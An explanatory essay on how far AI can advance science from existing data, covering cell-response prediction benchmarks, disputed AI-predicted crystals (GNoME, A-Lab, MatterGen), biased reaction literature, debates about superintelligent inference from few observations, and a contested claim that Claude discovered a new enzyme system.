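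In Arc's analysis of the ten best entries in the public ranking, the models mostly predicted what cells have in common and missed what is specific to each. The measured responses to the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, but the models' predictions had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models don't yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

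Noise may account for part of both findings. It makes two measured responses look less alike than they are. If it had reduced the similarity by 30%, the true similarity would be 0.79, which is within the range of the predictions. Noise also hides small changes, so some of the 500 genes may respond after all. Noise is less likely to explain why the entries did worst on a line of brain tumour cells in which a knockdown typically changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines of the final.

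### Data, noise or models?

The kind of data matters. In the 2025 benchmark, data from screens helped more than data from atlases, and the leading teams of 2026 all used measured perturbations, although they were free to use any of the 100 million cells in the public databases. Data from undisturbed cells are still useful for judging which previously screened cell lines a new one resembles, but none of these studies has shown that they can replace screens.

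The amount of data matters too, but the number of cells is a poor measure of it. Mao and colleagues combined four datasets to predict a fifth, all from K562 cells. Quadrupling the number of cells from the same four studies raised the correlation from 0.122 to 0.154 when they first used control cells to put the studies on a common scale, but hardly changed it when they merely pooled the data. Adding one dataset improved all six of their scores on average, while adding another from the same laboratory made all six worse. New genes and new types of cell, measured in comparable ways, would probably help more than repeating familiar experiments.

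Illumina's large lead also supports this, because a company that has screened 200 cell lines is more likely to have screened one that resembles the test line. The lead isn't proof, since Illumina's own method for deciding which past experiments to trust may also have contributed. FlowState came second with public data, after much work to make results from different laboratories comparable.

Better models have made less difference so far. The teams that placed second to seventh in 2026 used quite different tools but finished within 0.02 points of one another. This suggests that the data they shared limited their results, though most of them also used the same basic strategy, and a new one might do better. A cleaner test would train one model on atlas cells and another on the same number of perturbed cells, exclude every experiment on the test genes from both training sets, and compare the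 models on a new cell line.

The most likely explanation is therefore a shortage of varied interventional data, which noise makes worse. Many of the organisations that give this explanation also produce such data. One of them, Tahoe Therapeutics, calls data "the bottleneck". In January 2026 it announced that it would measure 120 million more cells with Arc Institute and the research organisation Biohub. The new dataset should cover 225,000 combinations of drugs and patients' cells. If models trained on it still predict much the same response in every type of cell, a shortage of data will be a less convincing explanation.

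## Do predicted materials and reactions hold up in the laboratory?

Chemists who predict new crystals have an advantage over biologists who predict how cells respond, because physicists know the equation that governs electrons. Chemists can use it to estimate the energy of a crystal that nobody has made. They cannot tell from that energy alone whether a laboratory can make the crystal, and published chemistry is a poor guide because chemists seldom report failed attempts.

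### When is a crystal stable?

A crystal is *thermodynamically stable* if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other materials. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −500 meV per atom relative to the pure elements, and someone proposes a new compound, AB₃. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and pure B, with half of them in AB, so the mixture's energy would be −250 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of AB₃ is −260 meV per atom, it is stable by 10 meV per atom, but if it is −240, AB₃ should tend to break down into AB and B.

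Chemists compare a new crystal with every known compound of the same elements in this way. The lowest energies available at each composition form the *convex hull*, and a crystal on the hull is stable. A crystal on the hull can end up above it when someone finds another compound. If AB₂ turns out to have an energy of −350, three-quarters of the atoms in AB₃ could form AB₂, leaving the rest as pure B. That mixture has an energy of −262.5, so AB₃ at −260 no longer counts as stable.

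A crystal can exist without being stable. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but changes into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

### 381,000 crystals on a computer

The largest search of this kind is Google DeepMind's GNoME, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They started from crystal databases as of March 2021 and generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy. The researchers checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory, the standard approximate method, then trained the network on the results and repeated the process. Over six rounds, the proportion of checked structures that proved stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

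That 80% is the share of the network's predictions that density functional theory calculations confirmed, not the share of the crystals that laboratories could make. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals. Many were no longer stable once they were also compared with one another, which left 381,000 new crystals on the updated hull.

While GNoME was running, chemists elsewhere kept making new crystals, and 736 structures in the main database of experimental crystals matched GNoME's predictions. At least some of the predictions therefore describe real crystals. The matches make up 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, but that is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. It is also unknown how many of the others chemists had tried and failed to make.

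Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, argue that a proposed material should be credible, novel and useful, and report "scant evidence" of compounds among GNoME's predictions that are all three. Their most important objection is that GNoME assigns elements to separate positions when they would be mixed in a real crystal. In its version of TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions, making the material a variant of a known compound, La₂SeO₂.

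GNoME misses this because its calculations apply at absolute zero, where only energy matters. At higher temperatures, *entropy* favours disorder, because there are vastly more ways to scatter atoms than to put them in order. If two elements share a set of positions equally, random mixing lowers the free energy by

kT ln 2

per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, a common temperature for making such crystals, this is 76 meV. If one atom in five is on a shared position, it comes to 15 meV per atom, which is more than the margin that made AB₃ stable.

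Artificially ordering atoms tends to reduce a crystal's symmetry, and this also shows in the GNoME database. Over 98% of known crystals have some symmetry beyond simple repetition, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), but Cheetham and Seshadri counted 39,382 GNoME structures, 10% of the database, that have none.

Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten GNoME entries at random and matched all ten to known structures. This makes it unlikely that most of GNoME's structures are new, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the entries had new structures, a sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time. A new composition with a known structure can also be valuable, and Cheetham and Seshadri accept that GNoME's overall compositions are credible.

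Cheetham and Seshadri also question how useful the predicted compounds are. They found 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Merchant and colleagues had listed 528 promising conductors of lithium ions, which could be used in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that these compounds often contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let ions move easily but tend to make the compounds break down at a battery's voltage.

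### A robot rediscovers Naples yellow

On the same day as the GNoME paper, *Nature* published the first results from the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from calculations like GNoME's. Models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements of the product. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm suggested a different recipe.

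A crystalline powder scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on where its atoms are. To identify a compound, researchers calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure to fit the measurements. The A-Lab did this automatically. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through its results by hand, including two compounds that the team had made with human help. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper counted as full successes:

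| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

Five of the compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In one of the five, the A-Lab's target had tin and antimony in separate positions. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 of them, so the measured pattern would look almost the same whether the two were ordered or mixed. Leeman and colleagues argue that the known disordered compound is therefore the better explanation. They concluded that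 the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, although they had to reconstruct its measurements from published graphs and do not claim that their fits are definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already responded to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and provided further data to support the claim that the A-Lab had made the compounds.

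In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data, then reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for the other four inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. They also changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials".

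The critics were therefore right about novelty. The two sides use different standards to judge whether the robot made its targets. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partially disordered version of a target as a success. The A-Lab showed, by that standard, that a robot can often make a compound with the intended composition and basic structure, but it did not show that the ordered crystals in the database exist.

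### Why sixteen "stable" crystals did not form

The A-Lab's failures are more informative than its successes, because most laboratories would not have published them. It failed to make 17 targets, 16 of which were stable according to the calculations. Szymanski and colleagues investigated why each attempt failed.

They attributed three of the 16 failures to errors in the physics. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but density functional theory puts it 120 meV per atom above the hull. With the correct energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would not have looked stable. A similar error may explain one of GNoME's stranger proposals, TbSmF₃₀, which is full of fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that the calculations do not compare solids with gases accurately enough.

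*Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) points out that GNoME's stability verdicts are based on the functional PBE. When Merchant and colleagues switched to a more accurate functional, 84% of their crystals with two or three elements remained stable, compared with about 90% of those in the Materials Project, an established database, so perhaps one prediction in six depends on the choice of functional.

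The other 13 failures involved synthesis, which the stability calculation does not cover. In 11 cases, a step in the reaction was too slow. In another, an ingredient evaporated, and in the last, the sample melted and formed a glass. The convex hull shows which arrangement of atoms has the lowest energy, but not whether the atoms can reach it during four hours in a furnace. When the researchers ground up some of the slow samples and heated them to a higher temperature, two more targets formed. Overall, only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, and Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relationship between how stable a target was and whether the robot could make it.

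The mistake about novelty came from gaps in the databases. The A-Lab's team treated a compound as new if it was in the Materials Project but not in the database of experimental crystals. Leeman and colleagues note that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds of this kind and that the experimental database lacks many of them. Neither a more accurate energy calculation nor a better furnace would have revealed that a compound was already known.

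### A model that never sees a failure

Organic chemists, by contrast, usually know which molecule they want and need to find conditions that will produce it. In a *Suzuki coupling*, a palladium catalyst joins two carbon-based fragments, and the chemist has to choose a solvent, a base and several other ingredients. The *yield* is the amount of product obtained, as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could give. Many thousands of examples have been published, and a model trained on them might learn which conditions give the best yield for a new pair of fragments.

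But published yields don't represent what chemists typically get. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* analyses more than 62,000 examples of a related reaction, which joins carbon to nitrogen. Reported yields tend to be high in both papers and patents, possibly because chemists kept adjusting reactions that gave low ones.

To see how this affects a model, suppose chemists try a reaction 1,000 times, mostly in a familiar solvent, and publish only the attempts that work.

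| | Attempts | Successes | Share of published reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent A | 900 | 360 (40%) | 82% |
| Solvent B | 100 | 80 (80%) | 18% |

A model trained on the 440 published reactions learns that chemists usually use A. It cannot learn that B works twice as often, because the data include no failures. If its developers test it on other published reactions, it can get 82% right by predicting A every time. Adding the 560 failures would reveal the true success rates.

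*Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (Beker, Roszak and colleagues, 2022) found much the same thing in real data. The team collected more than 10,000 published Suzuki couplings of ring-shaped fragments common in drugs, and trained models to predict only the solvent and the base. The models ranged from simple neural networks to the most advanced then available, but none did significantly better than choosing the solvent and base chemists had used most often. Beker and colleagues suggest that the data reflected chemists' personal preferences and the reagents they had to hand, and lacked negative results.

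Models can score well on a similar task without overcoming this problem. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022) trained models on the drug company AstraZeneca's electronic laboratory notebooks. About 90% of the time, the ingredients the chemist had used were among a model's top three suggestions. This score measures agreement with AstraZeneca's chemists, not whether something they didn't try would have worked better. Genheden and colleagues also found that such models need regular retraining because chemists' choices change over time. The laws of chemistry do not change, so the models had at least partly learned current practice, though practice also improves as better catalysts appear.

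In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* (2022), Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues used case studies to examine how these biases in selecting experiments and reporting results affect what a model learns. They concluded that negative examples are of the utmost importance.

Even a record that includes every failure can mislead. If chemists in the example had saved solvent B for easy molecules, B would look better than it is, because the difficulty of the molecule would be a confounder. An experiment that tries every solvent on every molecule avoids both problems. Pfizer did this for one Suzuki coupling in 2018, when it ran 5,760 combinations of ingredients and published the results, which ranged from complete failure to complete success. *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* (Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) uses Pfizer's data to study how the reaction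 works, and reports that researchers increasingly share datasets of this kind.

Several of the chemists who reported the discouraging result on Suzuki couplings soon got a much better one by running new experiments. Angello, Rathore and colleagues (2022) let an algorithm choose which reactions a robot should run next (*Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*). The conditions they found doubled the average yield compared with a widely used standard, and Chemistry World called them the best general conditions yet for such couplings.

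### What happened to later predictions?

Since 2023, developers have moved from screening lists of candidate crystals to using *generative models*, which propose crystals directly. *Crys-JEPA* (2026) reports that these models rarely propose crystals that are both stable and new. The models are trained mainly on known stable crystals, so a model that stays close to its training data tends to repeat it, and even small changes to a known crystal can make it unstable.

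Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, is the best-known example. Its developers used it to design crystals with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposed crystals, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals, which is reasonably close. But the tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed at random, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound that had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. The A-Lab's critics had warned a year earlier about mistaking known disordered compounds for new materials.

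Other researchers have tried to predict which crystals laboratories can make. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applies such a model to an enlarged GNoME database of 554,054 structures and classifies 347,833 of them as possible to synthesise. It also identifies 17 that laboratories had recently made. But existing crystals can only show whether the model rejects crystals that can be made. To find out whether it accepts too many, researchers would have to try to make a random sample of the 347,833 and report every failure.

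GNoME has had at least one apparent success with new materials. Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, reported in a presentation that Miura and colleagues had made new four-element chlorides, using GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide their experiments. However, the 2026 review *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of crystals that AI has identified as stable with the several hundred that laboratories had made when the predictions were published.

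Recent successes with catalysts have also depended on new experiments. In June 2026, North Carolina State University announced a laboratory that searches through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. It found catalysts that let chemists choose which product a reaction makes (*Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, NC State, 2026).

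Predictions have had clearer success with drug-like molecules. In 2025, Aarti Krishnan and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere used generative models to design new antibiotics, and other models to predict which designs would kill bacteria. They selected about 170 designs, but chemists could make only 24. Seven of the 24 worked against the intended bacteria in the laboratory. In mice, one of the seven treated drug-resistant gonorrhoea, and another cleared a skin infection caused by MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

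Seven out of 24 is a high rate for this kind of search. When some of the same researchers earlier tested about 39,000 existing compounds on a related strain of bacteria, only about 1% were active. Such screens also help to explain the later success, because the team used their results, which included every inactive compound, to train the models that judged the new designs. The models had no comparable record of molecules that chemists had tried and failed to make, and far more of the selected designs failed at synthesis than in the tests on bacteria.

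## How much could a far better reasoner learn from data it did not choose?

The failures in cell biology and chemistry came from today's models, so they cannot show what a far better reasoner would find in the same records. No reasoner can choose between explanations that fit the records equally well. But sometimes an explanation nobody has thought of fits the records best, and people disagree about how often that happens.

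### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that people miss a great deal is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker is one bit of a message. After seven weeks, people have about four million bits, which seem to form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of study, two explanations remain. The grid might be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or a cellular automaton, whose cells change by a fixed rule.

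People show bright students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data after the fact. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but not the automaton's next step. From a few more grids, physicists work out laws of motion for a universe they have never visited. The people in the story stand for a superintelligent AI, and the slow, not very bright senders stand for us.

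Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence "hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. Yudkowsky notes that its laws are short and that Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it.

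He accepts that data contain limited information, but thinks the limit is far higher than people assume. On average, one bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability, so 27 bits could be enough to pick out one of 100 million equally likely hypotheses. A single uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 × 480 pixels of 24 bits each, contains 7.4 million bits. Most of these are redundant or describe details such as the apple's skin, but a few thousand might be enough to identify the laws.

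A less efficient reasoner can often compensate by using more data. Suppose one person rules out half of the remaining hypotheses each day and another rules out a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs about 30 days to get down to one, and the second needs about 72. But neither could use webcam footage of the falling apple to choose between general relativity and Newton's theory. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by something like 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton, while one webcam pixel covers about two millimetres.

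Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, which doesn't require a reason to believe it. He writes that the theory would perhaps not be the dominant hypothesis. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, also from 2008, the superintelligence sees one apple fall and considers that the theory "might be worth testing". Thinking of the right theory would still be a great advantage, since a scientist who has done so knows what to measure next.

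### Two apples and a breeze

In 2023, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to a stronger version of the claim, in which the superintelligence gives Newtonian gravity a high probability and general relativity a decent one. titotal grants that a few frames might reveal solid objects, three dimensions and constant acceleration. After that, each new frame adds less because it mostly repeats earlier ones.

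The frames might even count against Newton's theory. It implies that two apples attract each other, but in a video they fall side by side without drawing together. titotal's arithmetic for two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, contains some slips:

| | titotal's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
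| Distance each moves in ten seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they touch, with no other forces | 5 days | About 29 hours |

Even with the corrections, a superintelligence could not detect the apples' attraction to each other in the footage. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times harder than the other apple pulls it. Averaging over more footage might not remove the breeze's effect, because two neighbouring apples could alter the airflow in a way that always pushes them together. Cavendish had to rule out such draughts to measure the attraction between lead weights.

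titotal also lists simpler explanations for the fall. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The evidence that favoured general relativity was subtler still. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and 43 arcseconds of this turning per century (titotal gives 38) had no Newtonian explanation. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

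The spaceship, though, supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a closed room can tell gravity from acceleration, so a reasoner who took the spaceship seriously would have begun to develop his theory.

Readers who defended Yudkowsky added that Newton's theory is not the obvious default. Newton's theory and general relativity both imply an inverse-square law in everyday conditions, and a mind fluent in curved geometry might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's, though much harder to solve. titotal conceded that general relativity may have been the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew. But Einstein knew the laws of electromagnetism, which three pictures of an apple do not contain.

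A better defence is that the frames are evidence of more than falling, because they show that the laws of nature allow apples and beings who build cameras and AI systems. With unlimited computing power, a reasoner could simulate every universe with short laws and keep those that produce such beings. titotal's own pictures are a difficult case for this defence because both came from graphics software that used neither theory of gravity. The reasoner would have to infer the physics of the artist's world from how the artist chose to depict apples. It would also need more computing power than any machine could have, since even a few hundred quantum particles are generally too many to simulate exactly.

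The frames give almost no reason to believe general relativity over its rivals, as titotal argues, but Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligence would think of the theory. Titotal also acknowledges that no real AI is close to this position, because real systems are trained on the results of centuries of experiments.

### Eight minutes of arc

The history of astronomy is a more realistic test, since astronomers have mostly worked with objects they could not move. Johannes Kepler inherited Tycho Brahe's planetary records, which were usually accurate to about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Kepler's best circular orbit for Mars disagreed with some of the recorded positions by eight arcminutes. Older records could be wrong by ten, so an astronomer using them would have seen no problem with the circle. Kepler knew that Tycho's were more accurate, so he gave up the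 circle. In 1609, after years of calculation, he published the elliptical orbit, which a modern computer could fit in seconds.

No amount of calculation could have shown Kepler from planetary positions alone that the Earth moves. In Tycho's system, the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, so the planets appear in the same directions as they would if the Earth moved. Direct evidence of the Earth's motion came from the stars. In 1729 James Bradley reported that their apparent positions shift with the Earth's velocity, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured how one star's apparent position changes when seen from different points on the Earth's orbit. Both men needed new observations of a different kind, but neither had to run an experiment.

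The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's work shows how far reasoning from records can go, and how it can fail. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of looking. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning too fast, by 38 arcseconds a century according to titotal. He proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, which astronomers looked for over decades but which does not exist. The known law of gravity could explain Uranus's path once Neptune was included, but it was wrong for Mercury's orbit, and Le Verrier had no way to know this before someone looked.

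### Did Einstein do it from an armchair?

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Einstein. In *Einstein’s Speed*, he argues that Einstein worked out what the known laws had in common and used this to predict the law of gravity. *Einstein’s Arrogance* adds that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the right equations, because otherwise he could have thought of them only by luck. A commenter on that essay replied that most theorists are confident and wrong, so Einstein may have been the one who happened to guess right.

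Yudkowsky answers that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. He also warns that we remember the people who reached the right answer first on the least evidence, which makes bold reasoning look more reliable than it is. Einstein's later career supports the warning. The New Atlantis' *Einstein’s Masterpiece* notes that he never achieved the unified theory of the basic forces that he went on to look for.

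Yudkowsky is probably wrong that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to check the finished theory, and that he made no mistake along the way that needed evidence to correct it. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of the theory accounted for only 18 of the missing arcseconds. Einstein later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version.

Einstein's starting points also came from measurement. The New Atlantis reports that both postulates of his earlier theory of special relativity had significant experimental support. General relativity also relies on the fact that objects of different mass and material fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had tested with a sensitive balance to about one part in 20 million. According to *Einstein Defiant* (2004), Einstein told an audience that the basic concepts of physics are free inventions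 and cannot be logically derived from experiment. Even if his ideas did originate that way, he may still have needed experiments to know which ones to keep.

### How do you test a claim about the distant past?

Geologists and palaeontologists cannot rerun the past, so some experimental scientists regard their work as less rigorous. The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in 2001 and 2002 that historical scientists have a sound method of their own. They propose several explanations for puzzling traces, then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation predicts and the others do not.

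She expects such traces to exist because most events leave far more evidence than anyone needs to infer them. A few shards of glass show that a window broke, even if someone has swept up the rest. To predict that a ball would break the window, one would have to know the ball's path, the strength of the glass and whether anyone was standing in the way.

One of her examples is the asteroid that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues reported that a clay layer of the right age was rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Volcanoes were a rival explanation. Later, geologists found that the layer contained quartz grains with bands of damage that volcanoes were not known to produce, and in 1991 researchers identified a huge buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

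Derek Turner, another philosopher, objects that nature also destroys traces, sometimes before anyone can read them. He once gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something scientists would probably never learn. But in 2010, researchers worked out the colours of some feathered dinosaurs by comparing microscopic pigment structures in fossils with those of living birds. So people can badly underestimate what old evidence contains, though reading it in this case also required powerful microscopes and living birds for comparison.

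Historical sciences rely heavily on results from experimental ones. Geologists recognised the damaged quartz because they had seen the same bands at nuclear test sites and in laboratory shock experiments. Astronomers also depend on laboratories. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that dark lines in sunlight match the colours that elements give off in a flame, so they could identify sodium in the Sun without a solar sample.

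In 1868, astronomers saw a yellow line in the Sun's spectrum that matched no known element, and some of them proposed a new one, helium. William Ramsay found it on Earth in 1895. Astronomers also attributed unexplained lines from glowing clouds of gas to "nebulium", and others from the Sun's outer atmosphere to "coronium". Decades later, physicists used laboratory spectra and atomic theory to show that these lines come from oxygen and iron that have lost some of their electrons, not from new elements. Astronomers can discover a great deal about distant objects largely because the same physics applies to matter that can be studied on Earth.

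### Fish oil, and a headache

A reasoner with access to a library can also use other people's experiments. The standard example of this *literature-based discovery* is Don Swanson's proposal that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome because it thins the blood. Some of the papers on fish oil reported experiments in which people took it, so Swanson had interventional evidence that it thins the blood.

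Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues tested fish oil in a small randomised trial in 1989, cooling patients' hands to try to bring on an attack. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cooling failed to cause an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. That is encouraging, but with so few patients the difference could be luck. In 1988, Swanson also proposed from the literature that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. Two trials of magnesium published in 1996 had conflicting results, with fewer attacks in one and no benefit in the other.

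Such chains can easily mislead. A drug that thins the blood might also narrow blood vessels, which could make Raynaud's worse. A better reasoner would notice more of these complications if somebody had published them. It could also read far more than Swanson, which matters because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of papers. Pairing 10,000 substances with 10,000 diseases gives 100 million pairs, so if one wrong pair in 1,000 looked convincing, the reader would have about 100,000 false leads.

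### From Kepler to Newton in a neural network

AI lets researchers repeat Kepler's task under controlled conditions. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, then looked for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network could predict orbits without anything like a law of gravity, much as Kepler could.

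This was at least partly a limit of the network, rather than of learning from observation. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that three changes to the training produced a different outcome. When the network predicted positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list, and trained on slightly noisy inputs, it fitted ellipses to the orbits. When the researchers also let it see only the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that matched Newtonian forces. Two or three neighbouring points are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, and a force law gives the next step from there.

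The third change in effect builds into the network the assumption that the future depends only on the present state, which physicists already knew to be a good assumption about planets. Pablo Lemos and colleagues also supplied assumptions in 2022, when they recovered Newton's law of gravity from 30 years of data on the real solar system. They built in two of Newton's laws of motion and the principle that physics is the same in every place and direction. In both cases the orbits contained enough information to find the law, but only with the right assumptions. A far better reasoner might think of these assumptions itself, but it would still need some way to tell which ones apply to an unfamiliar system.

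Text can provide that kind of help. Lampinen and colleagues, whose agent learned to experiment from records of an expert's experiments, also trained agents on data in which several features of the right object always occurred together. These data alone could not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned from written explanations, which supplied the missing causal information, could choose correctly when the researchers later separated the features.

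### Who found the enzymes?

The most prominent recent claim of discovery from existing data is the AI company Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026). Anthropic said that its Claude model had needed only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that biologists use in perturbation screens, comes from a natural defence system in bacteria.

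About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. Anthropic says this work would take an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. A team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system.

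Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He says the group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and suspects that Claude drew on them (The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained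 on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

Outsiders cannot tell from what either side has published whether Claude drew on Mestre's drafts. If it did, the case is weak evidence of what an AI system can find by itself. But by both accounts, the enzymes could be found in existing data, and most biologists had missed them. Part of that data came from an experiment someone else had run, so the search did not rely on observation alone.

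Neither account explains what ART does. Hindustan Times reports that its function is unknown, that people did all the laboratory work, and that the results had not yet been peer reviewed. Early experiments suggest that biologists might be able to program it, as they already do with CRISPR.

The history of CRISPR suggests how much further a better reasoner could get with existing data. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for. In 2005, Francisco Mojica and others matched the DNA between the repeats to known viruses and proposed that bacteria use it to recognise them. They could not have done this in 1987, because the databases contained too few sequences to match. In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues added pieces of viral DNA to the CRISPR region of a yoghurt bacterium, which made it resistant to the virus. When they removed the pieces, the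 bacterium lost its resistance.

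## Does the need for experiments limit how fast AI can advance science?

A far better reasoner might have worked out what CRISPR was for in an afternoon, but Barrangou's team would still have had to wait just as long for bacteria to grow to confirm it.

Kevin Kelly argued that the need for experiments limits how fast AI can advance science in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was criticizing a scenario in which a superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make short proteins, and has advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly replied that nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature, because too many of the necessary experiments have not been done. Those experiments take days, months or years, since an AI cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster, but somebody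 would have to check it against a real one.

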